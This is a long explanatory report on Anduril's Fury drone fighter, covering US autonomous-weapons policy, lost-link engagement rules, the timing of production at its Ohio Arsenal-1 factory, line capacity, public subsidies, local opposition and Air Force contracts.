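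Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review as long as they have no autonomous mode. The Pentagon must document why a weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding. The June contracts moved Fury into engineering and manufacturing development, so if the Air Force is relying on this exemption, the first document should already exist.

Another exemption covers weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by selecting and engaging "materiel" targets (roughly, equipment rather than people) while an operator supervises and can step in. A Fury that autonomously shot down an attacking drone might qualify. It is much less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter counts as materiel.

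Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* identifies a weakness in the categories. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The Eglin agents are a mild example, since they could carry out a simulated shot but the testers required them to wait for permission. If Fury's software works the same way, a permission step in the code separates semi-autonomous from autonomous operation. The directive partly covers this by requiring senior review for a weapon with both modes and forbidding commanders to modify a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without approval.

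All of this may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also calls for autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command and keeps commanders personally accountable for its obligations on the use of AI.

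A week later Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Other senators proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), dated 8 June. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel later approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. It also reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

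The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available, although the Pentagon could have revised it without publishing the change. For Fury, looser testing rules would probably matter sooner than new definitions, because the Air Force already plans to have people authorise its shots.

### When the radio link fails

Jamming could cut the link after the F-22 pilot has authorised Fury to attack a particular enemy fighter but before Fury fires. The 2023 directive has no clause specifically on lost links, but it requires designers to prepare for failures caused by jamming and degraded communications, and its other rules partly answer whether Fury may still fire.

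Fury may fire if it is still tracking the same fighter within the area and time the pilot intended. The pilot has selected the target, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to decide when to fire.

If Fury loses the fighter in a turn and picks up a similar aircraft two minutes later, a person or the software has to decide whether it is the same one. The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, so software that made this decision alone would come close to selecting a target. A weapon that cannot complete an attack in line with the operator's intentions must break it off or get further input from the operator, and with the link down, Fury can only break off.

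The rule is harder to apply to groups of aircraft. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class, such as every fighter of a certain model. If the pilot approved an attack on a flight of four and two more aircraft joined it after the link failed, Fury would be allowed to attack only the original four. Its ability to follow that rule would depend on whether its sensors could tell them apart from the newcomers.

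The most troubling case is a pilot learning, after losing contact with the drone, that its target is friendly. The directive requires that operators be able to stop an operator-supervised autonomous weapon during an attack. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't include this requirement, though a separate principle calls for the ability to deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Air forces already accept a similar risk with missiles that home in on a target by themselves after launch, but a missile is in the air only briefly, while a drone could remain authorised to attack for much longer.

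A cautious designer would make every authorisation expire after a set time, or as soon as the drone loses track of its target. But an enemy could then disarm the whole fleet by jamming it. The directive leaves room for this objection because, under its definition, minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. A forged message could be worse than no message, and the conference panel acknowledged the risk of spoofed communications.

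How Fury would behave in any of these cases is not public. Its behaviour probably depends on settings such as how long an authorisation lasts. The Air Force has good reason to keep these settings secret, because an enemy who knew them could plan around them.

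## What "three months early" measures

The claim that Fury production began three months early is accurate, but it refers only to when work started at Anduril's Ohio factory. The company had already built Furys elsewhere, and it did not finish the first one in Ohio until late July.

### The dates

The July target dates from 16 January 2025, when Anduril chose Ohio as the site for Arsenal-1. Anduril (2025) wrote that "the first products will be manufactured beginning in July 2026" if it received the permits and the state and local incentives. *Ohio Partners with Anduril to "Rebuild the Arsenal"*, a release from the Office of the Ohio Governor, described the same month as a target. Neither text named the first product, and Anduril announced a year later that it would be Fury.

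On 29 January 2026, Anduril brought the date forward, writing in a blog post that it would start production in the second quarter, according to Jarrell (2026), *Anduril shares update on Arsenal-1 project in Pickaway County*, and Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril's Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead*. Chomsky's *Anduril advances Arsenal-1 project in Ohio* gives the timing as "by the second quarter", which allows a slightly earlier start.

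In mid-March Palmer Luckey said the first lines would start within weeks and "We're ahead of schedule," in Axios' *Anduril's Ohio weapons plant goes live "in a matter of weeks"* (2026). Reporters toured the building on 19 March, just before work began, and the company said on 23 March that work had started. The exact start date is not public, but 23 March should be right to within a few days.

| Baseline | Date | How early a start on 23 March was |
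|---|---|---|
| January 2025 target, first day of July | 1 July 2026 | 100 days |
| January 2025 target, last day of July | 31 July 2026 | 130 days |
| January 2026 forecast, first day of the quarter | 1 April 2026 | 9 days |
| January 2026 forecast, last day of the quarter | 30 June 2026 | 99 days |

A hundred days is three months and about a week. Most reports rounded this to three months, including Plant Services and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Begins Production of 'Fury' Drones at New Arsenal-1 Factory*. DroneXL (2026) put the gap at "roughly four months", which is also fair. Anduril had named only a month, not an exact day, and the gap to the middle of July is closer to four months than to three.

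Anduril started only about a week before the second quarter, when its January 2026 forecast had production beginning. That whole quarter falls before July, so by the end of January, ten weeks before the Times article, the company already expected to beat its original target. If something made Anduril hurry, it had probably done so by then.

### The rollout on 27 July

Anduril showed the first finished Ohio-built Fury to government officials, workers and their families on 27 July 2026. In March, executives had told Air & Space Forces Magazine to expect the first aircraft "this summer", so the company met that forecast too.

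The aircraft took 126 days from the start of production to rollout, and it appeared in July, the month Anduril had first given for manufacturing to begin. If the 2025 announcement meant finished products in July, Anduril was on time rather than early. However, the announcement's wording, "manufactured beginning in," fits the start of work better.

If Anduril had waited until 1 July and then built at the same speed, the first Fury would have left the line on 4 November. The early start therefore brought the first aircraft forward by a little over three months, assuming that the team would not have worked faster after a July start. It might have, because the building would have been more complete and perhaps more parts would have been in stock.

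Anduril used a different number in a post quoted by The Aviationist (2026): "557 days ago, Arsenal-1 didn't exist." The company was counting from the announcement of 16 January 2025, and the figure is unrelated to the 556 days it gives for Fury's path to first flight. At least one building may already have been standing, since Mike Carey, an Ohio congressman, said in the 2025 announcement that the investment would transform "an empty hangar". Much of Arsenal-1 was still unbuilt in July 2026. The main hangar was incomplete and the second building was a shell, according to Shillcock, and Anduril expects to finish the campus in 2035.

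### Five meanings of "production"

People use "production" for at least five Fury milestones: building prototypes in California, starting work in Ohio, rolling out a finished aircraft, delivering one to the Air Force, and building them at a steady rate. Only the start of work in Ohio came three months early.

Anduril built prototypes in California well before the first Ohio rollout. It told Air & Space Forces Magazine in March that it had already produced some YFQ-44As at existing facilities, but declined to say how many. The Aviationist identified two by their tail numbers, 25-1001 and 25-1003, and the gap in the numbering suggests a third. Chomsky reports that the company says it went from a clean-sheet design to a finished aircraft in 365 days. If that count starts with the April 2024 contract, Anduril finished its first Fury around April 2025, when ground testing began, about 15 months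 before the Ohio rollout.

Anduril says it had already used full-rate production processes and tooling on those prototypes to find problems early, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril launches FQ-44 Fury serial production*, so they were not quite hand-made one-offs. Jason Levin of Anduril told Defense One that the company was "moving production of YFQ-44 into our Arsenal facility". By his description, the March milestone was partly a relocation. Anduril had also prepared staff in advance, hiring its first 25 Ohio employees in July 2025 and training them at its California headquarters.

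The relocation still mattered because Anduril designed the Ohio line for much larger numbers. But Fury had first become hardware about a year earlier, which the phrase "production begins" can obscure.

Even the first aircraft to roll out in Ohio is hard to classify. Anduril's post called it a YFQ-44A, the prototype name, almost six weeks after the Air Force had dropped the Y. That may have been a mistake, but Anduril did begin the aircraft when its only Air Force contract for Fury was for prototypes. It finished the aircraft after winning a production contract. It is not public whether the Air Force will treat it as another test aircraft or as the first of its production order.

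An aircraft counts as delivered when the Air Force formally accepts it, normally after ground tests and at least one flight. In March, Anduril was still building a hangar for ground testing near the factory. The June contract requires the company to deliver an initial set of production aircraft for testing, validation and fielding, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft*. As of early December 2026, more than four months after the rollout, there was no public report of an Ohio-built Fury reaching the Air Force.

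That silence is only weak evidence that nothing has arrived. In Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026), Anduril said it will not specify how many Furys it is making because it does not want to reveal classified details of the order. A company that keeps the total secret might well deliver the first few aircraft without announcing it. Alternatively, the first aircraft may have needed corrections, or Anduril may have kept it for its own tests.

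A steady rate is the hardest of the five to establish from outside, because it depends on the intervals between aircraft, and one rollout gives no interval. At the July event, John Malone said the factory could build as many as 12 aircraft a month with three shifts (Donaldson, 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*). That figure is the factory's capacity, and the company has not published its actual output.

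The best public sign of growth is the number of workers. Arsenal-1 had about 140 at the rollout and, according to the October count in J News Network, more than twice as many 12 weeks later. This suggests that the line hasn't stalled, though some of the new employees may not be working on Fury.

Deliveries and the production rate matter far more to the Air Force than the start date. Anduril could begin three months early and still deliver its twentieth aircraft late if, for example, a landing gear supplier fell behind.

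### Whose schedule it was

The defence official who spoke to the Times said that production had started "three months ahead of schedule". The July date was Anduril's own target for its factory, and there is no public sign that the Air Force had asked for it. In news about weapons programmes, a schedule is often set in a contract between the Pentagon and a supplier, with consequences for missing it.

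When Anduril started the line, it had no Air Force production contract that could have contained such a deadline. Aviation Week reported in January 2026 that the return on Anduril's $900 million investment still depended on winning large orders, starting with a pending decision on Fury. In March, Breaking Defense described the company as seeking a follow-on contract, with only the 2024 award so far. The production contract came on 17 June, 86 days after work began in Ohio. By then the first aircraft was about two-thirds of the way through its 126 days.

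General Atomics also began manufacturing before it had an order, though only Anduril opened a new factory to do so. When the contracts came, David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said that manufacturing was "already well underway", according to Aviation Week.

Anduril chose its own target of July 2026 and announced it before it had its permits, so it would have been sensible to allow a few extra months for delays in construction or approvals. If those delays never came, the company could beat the date without working faster than planned. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 100 days came from faster work and how much from a cautious target.

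The target can only have been so cautious, however. Anduril started a line at the site 431 days, or about 14 months, after announcing it, which is quick for an aircraft factory even with an existing building to start from. The line needed little heavy machinery, so Anduril could set up movable workstations while builders finished the rest of the building, without waiting for the whole campus. Ohio's governor had also publicly repeated the July date, and missing it would have embarrassed a company that sells itself on speed.

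### The other "early" claim

In June, the U.S. Air Force announced that it had awarded the production contracts "four months ahead of schedule". This is separate from Anduril's three-month claim, and the two don't add up to a seven-month lead for Fury. Anduril compared the start of work at its factory with its own 2025 announcement, while the Air Force compared the signing of contracts with its plan for deciding what to buy.

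That plan is harder to check than Anduril's because the service said publicly only that it expected a production decision in fiscal year 2026, as in the US Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*. It still gave that timeline when Fury first flew in October 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, so an award on 17 June was 105 days before the end of the published window.

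Those 105 days are about three and a half months, which someone could round up to four. A literal four months would put the expected award in mid-October, just after the fiscal year ended, and would mean the Air Force was using an internal date later than its public forecast. The Air Force has not published the expected award date it used, so either explanation is possible.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force said the early award showed that both designs were mature enough to move towards full-scale manufacturing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An early decision does show that officials were satisfied sooner than they had planned to be, but it is less direct evidence of maturity than test results would be, since an official under pressure to move fast can also decide early. Aviation Week reported that the Air Force expected to award the money for quantity production later,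 in fiscal 2027, once Congress had passed a budget.

Anduril told Manufacturing Business Technology that Fury had gone from prototype to production faster than any fighter in more than 50 years. That count runs from the prototype award in April 2024 to the production contract in June, almost 26 months later, so the factory's start in March and the rollout in July don't affect it. General Atomics won its prototype and production awards on the same days as Anduril, so its FQ-42A was just as fast by this measure.

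## How the production line works and how much it can build

Anduril says the Fury line at Arsenal-1 can build up to 150 aircraft a year. The company calculated that figure from the time an aircraft should spend at each of 22 workstations, assuming three shifts every day. It opened the line with about 30 people.

### The 22 workstations

Anduril's John Malone told Breaking Defense that each station has roughly the same amount of work. This matters because the aircraft all move to the next station at the same time. If one station needed eight days and the rest needed five, Anduril would finish an aircraft only every eight days, and most crews would spend three of those days waiting.

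Technicians assemble the structure at stations 1 to 4. The aircraft has no wheels at this point, and the building lacks the overhead cranes usually found in aircraft factories, so Anduril designed a wheeled cart to carry the plane. The company has built three versions of the cart in response to technicians' feedback, and each new version took about eight weeks.

Hydraulics, fuel lines and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) go in at stations 5 to 11. This is the hardest stretch, and Malone expects most quality problems to occur here. Pipes and wiring are difficult to inspect once other parts cover them, so a poor connection at station 6 could easily go unnoticed until the tests at the end.

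At station 12 the aircraft gets its landing gear and can roll on its own wheels. The wings and engine follow, and this phase runs to station 19, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The order has changed since December 2025, when Anduril was rehearsing with a mock-up and planned to install the landing gear at station 14, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Opens Doors Of The Fury's Future Home* (2026).

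The last three stations are only for testing, to check that all the systems work.

### Why Anduril builds Fury by hand

The factory is "automation-free to start", Malone told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Reporters who toured it in March 2026 found a mostly empty floor with simple workstations, which Axios compared to an Ikea. Ohio's 2025 release announcing the factory had quoted Anduril's chief executive on "software-driven manufacturing".

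Malone, who used to work at Tesla, told Breaking Defense that the company tried to automate everything at once for the Model 3. The automation threatened the increase in output it was supposed to deliver, and Tesla ended up building cars in a tent in the car park. For Fury, he would rather watch people build the first aircraft to see which tasks are worth automating. The likely candidates are painting, small subassemblies and moving the aircraft between stations.

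Keith Flynn, Anduril's head of production and a former Tesla and Toyota executive, told Aviation Week that training a person is usually easier than investing in automated equipment, and that Anduril can add the equipment later if the volume justifies the cost.

The comparison with Tesla is loose, but the difference in scale supports Malone's argument. Tesla was trying to build thousands of cars a week. A robot that fitted wings to Furys would handle about one aircraft a week with a single shift, and three with all shifts running. It would be hard to recover the cost of a complicated machine at that rate, even if it worked perfectly.

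Automating early would still have some advantages. Machines repeat a task more consistently than people do, and Anduril's workers have had problems applying one adhesive correctly, so the company is changing the process to eliminate the adhesive. Automation would also reduce the number of people Anduril has to find and train. Adding it later may cost more than Flynn implied, because Anduril may have to redesign parts that suit human hands before robots can handle them.

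Flynn said Anduril would drill about a third of the holes in the first batch of Furys before assembly and extend the method gradually, starting with the simplest parts. Predrilling is meant to make the parts line up so that technicians only have to insert the fasteners. Carmakers have done this with great success, Aviation Week reported, but aircraft makers have had mixed results, including delays and cost overruns on complex shapes.

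Nearly everything on the line is movable, so the company can rearrange the floor if the aircraft changes or another product needs the space. Power and other utilities come down from rails above the stations. Malone said that a massive robot for installing wings would have been very hard to change afterwards. In its June statement, carried in COTS Journal's *Anduril Wins Production Contract for U.S. Air Force CCA Program*, Anduril said this flexibility lets it revise the production system and the aircraft in parallel. That is useful while the aircraft is still in testing, when a design change could otherwise mean scrapping expensive fixed tooling.

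The 30 launch workers trained on the prototypes in California. At first they follow each aircraft through all 22 stations, so they know the whole process and can spot problems that span stations. As output grows, each technician will work at one or two stations, and eventually at only one. Malone said a specialist would then need to know only about two and a half days' worth of work, which makes new employees faster to train. Specializing also makes them less flexible, so the company is relying on the first group to find most of the flaws in the process.

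### The arithmetic of 150 a year

With one eight-hour shift, each aircraft moves to the next station every five working days, so it takes 110 working days to pass through all 22 stations. When the line is full, there is an aircraft at every station, and one comes off the end with each move. Anduril would then finish an aircraft every five working days, or about 50 in a year of 250 working days. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 50 as the company's initial annual goal.

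Anduril told Inside Unmanned Systems that the line can build up to 50 aircraft for each shift, so three shifts could build up to 150. Work that takes one shift five eight-hour days, or 40 hours, would take about 1.7 days with three shifts working around the clock.

Malone gave reporters a different station time. He said that with three shifts, an aircraft would move on after "a day and six hours", which is 30 hours of work.

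| | One shift | Three shifts, 40 hours a station | Three shifts, 30 hours a station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days at each station | 5 | about 1.7 | 1.25 |
| Working days to pass through all 22 | 110 | about 37 | 27.5 |
| Aircraft in a 250-day year | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The 30-hour figure would give 200 aircraft a year, which doesn't fit the company's own capacity claim of 150. Inside Unmanned Systems used it to calculate that an aircraft could pass through the line in 27.5 working days, which is probably too short. The simplest explanation is a slip of the tongue or a mishearing, since 30 hours is a day and six hours, and 40 hours is a day and sixteen. Another possibility is that Anduril expects specialised technicians to need a quarter less time and has left some slack in the figure of 150.

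Malone's July estimate of up to 12 a month agrees with the lower figure, since it comes to 144 a year.

The first Ohio-built Fury took 18 weeks (90 weekdays, including any holidays) from the start of production to rollout, about four weeks less than the 110 working days in the single-shift plan. This is encouraging, because first aircraft usually take longer than later ones. But the line was otherwise empty, so the launch team could put many people on one aircraft, whereas a full line would spread them over 22. Anduril may also have used overtime, or parts already partly assembled in California. The result suggests that the process works and that 110 days is realistic for a single aircraft, but it is much weaker evidence that the company can finish one every week.

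### What could hold the line back

Anduril has kept its actual output secret. In March it declined to tell Breaking Defense the initial pace of production or how quickly Anduril would expand it after winning a production contract. According to Cushman, in *Anduril's Arsenal-1 facility aims to provide flexible capacity for defence production*, Flynn said the number of units Anduril was producing had risen 15-fold from 2025 to 2026. That figure covers all the company's products, including new ones, and it is much easier to increase production of small drones than of jets.

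The Ohio line could have finished at most about 19 aircraft by the end of November, assuming Anduril started a new one every week from 23 March and each took 18 weeks. The real number is probably well below that, since 30 people could hardly have started a new aircraft every week in the spring. Extra shifts in the autumn could have made up some of the difference.

Orders may limit output before factory capacity does. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in June that the Air Force plans to buy at least 150 aircraft from Anduril and General Atomics combined by the end of the decade. With three shifts, the Ohio line could in theory build that many in a year.

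Late parts are an obvious threat if Anduril does need the full rate. When a part is missing, technicians can hold the aircraft in place, which blocks everything behind it, or move it on and install the part later, which often means removing other parts to reach the gap. Malone told Breaking Defense that the line would initially have enough space to set aside a waiting aircraft. After that, he said, Anduril would depend on managing its suppliers well, and the slow start would let it find and help struggling suppliers before they could block the line.

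That is a reasonable answer for 2026, but it is less reassuring for a full line, because the spare space fills up as output rises and a supplier that can deliver one part a week may not be able to deliver three. Fury's design avoids castings and forgings, which are slow to obtain, but every aircraft still needs a Williams FJ44 engine. Building 150 aircraft a year therefore requires 150 engines from a company that also supplies business jets. Anduril makes its own landing gear, so it doesn't need an outside supplier for that part but has to produce it on time itself.

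Hiring also limits output. Running 22 stations on three shifts takes 66 crews. If each crew had four technicians, a number chosen only for illustration, the line would need 264, plus inspectors, engineers and people to move parts. The whole site had just over 300 employees in October, some of them in other jobs. That looks like easily enough for one shift, but three would be a stretch.

Anduril also has little experience of this kind of work. Aviation Week noted in January that of the three companies then in the running, only Anduril had never built large jet aircraft in series. General Atomics has delivered hundreds of Predator and Reaper drones. As a newcomer, Anduril has less practice at catching supplier or quality problems before they stop the line, though it may also avoid some of the industry's bad habits, as its executives suggest.

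### Who paid for the factory

Defence companies traditionally wait for a production contract before they pay for a factory. Palmer Luckey told Axios in March that Anduril could not risk waiting for the government to order and pay first. He imagined winning contracts for weapons to deter an invasion of Taiwan, taking three years to deliver them, and seeing the war start in the meantime. Flynn told Cushman that the company had planned to open the site in early 2027 and then moved the date to mid-2026.

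Anduril probably hasn't spent most of the roughly $1 billion it has committed to Arsenal-1, since most of the campus doesn't exist yet. Flynn described the billion as a commitment across the whole project. The grant agreement supports this, as it requires at least $910.5 million of capital investment over ten years, according to JobsOhio (2025), the development corporation that made the grant. Reports often say that Anduril has put in about $1 billion, and Breaking Defense wrote that it had "sunk" that much.

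The first building is an existing warehouse that Anduril leases, according to Barnes in *In Ohio, who really gets a say in Anduril weapons factories?*. It therefore needed less construction than the announcements suggest. Defense Daily lists 775,000 square feet of production space, while Cushman gives the size as about 866,000 square feet. The Fury line fills only part of the building. Building 2 will add roughly another million square feet, and the plan for 2035 is five million square feet on 500 acres.

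Ohio's support comes in three parts:

- JobsOhio is giving a grant of $310 million, payable over ten years. Anduril must keep its commitments for another 20 years after that.
- The state approved a tax credit with an estimated value of $452,263,789, according to the Ohio Governor's Office's *Governor DeWine Announces New Projects* (2025). It runs from 2026 to 2055 and is refundable, WOSU (2025) reported, so the state pays out whatever part of the credit exceeds the company's tax bill.
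- The project requested $70 million from a state fund that prepares industrial sites, according to the Office of the Ohio Governor. The state later allocated that sum to infrastructure at the neighbouring Rickenbacker airport, the Scioto Post reported.

Together these come to about $832 million, not far below the minimum Anduril itself has agreed to invest. This total slightly overstates the state's share, because much of the tax credit is decades away and money in 2050 is worth less than money now. The credit was the second-largest of its kind in Ohio's history, after a $475 million package for the chipmaker Intel, according to Axios' *Anduril promises major job growth for state tax breaks* (2025).

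In return, Anduril promised 4,008 jobs by 2035, with an average salary of about $132,000. The public support comes to roughly $208,000 per promised job. Anduril had filled about 140 of the jobs by the July rollout and passed 300 on 19 October, about 7.5 percent of the total. Hiring is so far in line with the company's application for county tax incentives, which predicted 301 employees in Building 1 by the end of 2026. Reaching 4,008 would mean adding about 400 jobs a year until 2035, and most of the buildings and product orders needed to support them do not exist yet.

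The job count comes from Anduril itself, as Salley (2026) points out in *Anduril says Wall Street is next*. The company hopes to go public within two years, and Salley expects that it would then have to disclose its order backlog and pace of production in official filings. As of mid-November, it had filed nothing.

### Objections near the site

The most specific local complaint is about zoning. Ross Larue, who farms near the site in Madison Township, collected signatures in 2022 to put the rezoning of farmland to a popular vote. He did so again in 2025 with Paul Loar, who also farms nearby. Neither vote took place. Election officials threw out the first petition after a dispute over a map and acreage figures, and disqualified dozens of signatures on the second. They denied that pressure from a developer had influenced their scrutiny.

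On 3 April 2025 a lobbyist for Anduril sent a legislator's aide a proposal to exempt the zoning of "megaprojects" from township referendums, Barnes reported, citing emails that a local activist obtained through a records request. The lobbyist described the farmers' petitions as a significant risk to the project. Six days later the Ohio House passed a budget bill that included the exemption, and a developer has since used it to rezone 170 more acres for the plant. Anduril and the legislator did not answer Barnes's questions. In March 2026 Larue sued the township officials and the developer over the rezoning.

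Larue says he is not fighting Anduril itself. He told Matter News that he wants residents to know what is coming before officials change the zoning (*Inside the diverse coalition united against Anduril*). County officials had hidden the company's name behind the codename "Project Thor". The township's trustees unanimously approved a rezoning for Anduril, saying it supported economic development and complied with the zoning rules, according to Scioto Post's *Madison Township Trustees Approve Rezoning for Anduril Project*.

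A broader coalition, No Ohio Anduril Plant, objects to the weapons, the company's ties with Israel and damage to the land. The initial plans involved clearing 76 acres of trees and affecting 5.6 acres of wetland. Anduril said it would compensate by buying credits from wetland and stream restoration schemes. Ohio's environmental agency held no public hearing. It said that the law did not require one, that few people had asked for one, and that it had answered every written comment. The US Army Corps of Engineers scheduled a hearing for January 2026, although it was not legally required to.

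Archaeologists were also concerned because a 1914 state map records a Native American mound on the site. Al Tonetti of the Ohio Archaeological Council called the developer's survey cursory. James Watson, a partner at the developer, CT Realty, replied that the survey had been thorough and had followed state law. He accused an organised group of wanting to disrupt the project regardless of the truth.

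Some residents of the trailer park beside Building 1 told Barnes they feared that their landlord would sell up and evict them, while one grandmother there supported Anduril because it contributed to the country's defence. Jay Wippel, a county commissioner, said at the rollout that local students have had to leave home to find good jobs, and that he hopes the factory will let them stay. One member of the coalition told Matter News that Ohio would get only a "hollowed out shell of robots and tech overlords", though Anduril has so far used almost no robots to build Fury.

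## What the Air Force has ordered

The Air Force has ordered Furys from Anduril but has not said how many. The number in most reports, 150, is a goal for Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42A combined, and the service hopes to reach it by the end of the decade.

### The contracts of 17 June 2026

Both companies won contracts for production and for engineering and manufacturing development, the stage in which a company finishes a design and prepares to build it in quantity. The Air Force awarded its software contracts separately on the same day. The aircraft contracts cover the first three lots, or batches. Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force declined to tell reporters how many aircraft each lot contains, according to Defense One (2026). He also did not say how the Air Force would divide the lots between the companies.

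The three lots may not add up to 150. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Helfrich said the service would award more production contracts for Increment 1 later. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the programme was on a path towards 150. The companies' descriptions also suggest a modest start. Anduril said it would deliver "an initial set" of aircraft and that the contract gave the Air Force a structure for buying further lots over several years, according to Trevithick. General Atomics' *U.S Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026) calls the company's award an "initial order".

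Helfrich said the Air Force went back to all five original bidders for the June awards, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, rather than extending the 2024 prototype contracts. Northrop offered an aircraft it had funded itself and lost. So when Anduril opened the Ohio line in March, it could still have lost the production contract to a company with far more experience building jets.

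### Why the Air Force bought both designs

Helfrich said the Air Force judged the bidders on schedule, cost and performance. In its announcement, the Air Force described the two winners as the most capable and cost-effective options, which explains why each was acceptable but not why the service needed both.

Trevithick argues that buying both reduces the risk in what is still a "high-risk program". A fault in one design need not stop the other. General Atomics paused its test flights for about six weeks after a crash in April. If the Air Force had ordered only that company's aircraft, it would have had no other design to test in the meantime. Helfrich said the crash did not influence the decision to choose two companies. Trevithick also notes that the designs are very different, so the Air Force can use each for what it does best. For example, the FQ-42A can carry a missile inside its internal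 bay, while Fury carries its weapons outside.

Buying two designs also has drawbacks. The Air Force will need two sets of spare parts and two maintenance courses, and its software suppliers will have to test on both aircraft. Each company gets a smaller order, which gives its workers less practice and spreads its factory's fixed costs over fewer aircraft. An even split of the 150 aircraft would give each company only 75.

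In return, the Air Force keeps a competitor in production. Helfrich said the number of aircraft it orders from each company would depend partly on how well that company delivers "capability at speed and scale". Anduril therefore had a reason to open its factory early that was unrelated to China. It could cite a working production line as evidence of speed, both in the June competition and when the Air Force divides up later lots. The Air Force has not said how it weighs speed against price or combat performance.

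### The price and the budget

The price of a Fury is classified. Helfrich said in June that the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of paying a third of the cost of an F-35, which works out at less than about $30 million per aircraft. He had told Defense One in March that it was beating the goal. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports that officials were still saying so in September.

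That gives only an upper limit on the price. Estimates have ranged from $5 million to $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*, and the two companies may well charge different amounts. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the mission autonomy software, which the Air Force licenses separately. If it doesn't, the comparison with an F-35 makes the drone look a little cheaper than it is, because both aircraft need their software to be of much use.

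The price could also rise. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in March that costs had stayed well within a limit officials set early on. But he added that the Air Force was finding more uses for the drones, including some jobs that crewed aircraft do now, and that this changed how it viewed cost. That may mean the Air Force is preparing to pay more for a more capable aircraft.

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying Increment 1 aircraft. That would pay for 33 aircraft at $30 million each, or about 50 at $20 million. The number would be lower if the money also has to cover spare parts and support equipment. Either way, the request is roughly in line with the goal of 150, which would need about 35 aircraft a year from the two companies.

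The U.S. Air Force reported in June that its leaders had defended its 2027 budget request before a Senate subcommittee. Congress decides how much of the request to fund and can attach conditions to the money. Its decision matters more than the June ceremony because the Air Force had planned to award money for quantity production only after a budget passed.

### How the target grew

Officials have given several targets for the fleet, and they have not all counted the same thing.

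| Date | Target | What it counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 100 | Increment 1 aircraft "on order or delivered" | 2029 |
| 29 April 2026 | More than 150 | Aircraft acquired | Before fiscal 2031 |
| 17 June 2026 | Over 150 | Combat-capable aircraft procured | End of the decade |
| 14 September 2026 | At least 500 | Aircraft in service | 2032 |

Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, gave Congress the first estimate of total purchases just after the service picked Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes. He thought the Air Force could eventually buy between 1,000 and 2,000 CCAs.

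By March 2026 the Air Force was reviewing the plan. White said its planners were asking whether to build more Increment 1 aircraft than the baseline, or to look sooner at Increment 2, the next batch of designs. They also had to consider that if the Increment 1 lines finish before Increment 2 is ready, factories will sit idle and trained workers will leave, so buying more of the first batch might be better value than it looks. White expected answers in the summer or autumn.

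The figure of 150 had already appeared in April budget testimony, which Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026) describes. Fiscal 2031 begins on 1 October 2030, so this is roughly the same goal that the Air Force repeated in June. In the June announcement, it also said it intended to field about 1,000 CCAs in the long run, including drones of various types and levels of complexity, not only Fury and the FQ-42A.

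Meink announced the largest change at a conference in September, when he said the Air Force intended to have at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, called this a step up from the service's recent plans. The step is bigger than the numbers alone suggest, because an aircraft can be "on order" once a contract is signed, but must be built, tested and delivered to a unit before it is in service. DefenseScoop took the 500 to be Increment 1 aircraft. Meink himself referred more loosely to "autonomous fighters like the Collaborative Combat Aircraft", so some Increment 2 aircraft might count if they arrive in time.

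The Air Force does not yet have the money for this. At $30 million each, 500 aircraft would cost $15 billion, about 15 times the 2027 request. Even at half that price, the Air Force would have to spend much more each year than it has requested so far. It also wants 500 drones of another type by 2032 to replace its MQ-9 Reapers, and tens of thousands of cheap cruise missiles by 2030. All of these will compete for the same budget.

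### General Atomics' production

General Atomics has not given a single clear date for its start of production, as Anduril did in March. The company said on 17 June that manufacturing was already well under way, but on 20 July it said in *GA-ASI Highlights CCA Leadership at Farnborough* (2026) that it was beginning "full-scale production". Both statements can be true if workers were making parts before the contract and the company expanded the work afterwards. At the end of July, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) described both companies as being in early manufacturing, which is probably a more accurate description than "full-scale production" in its ordinary sense.

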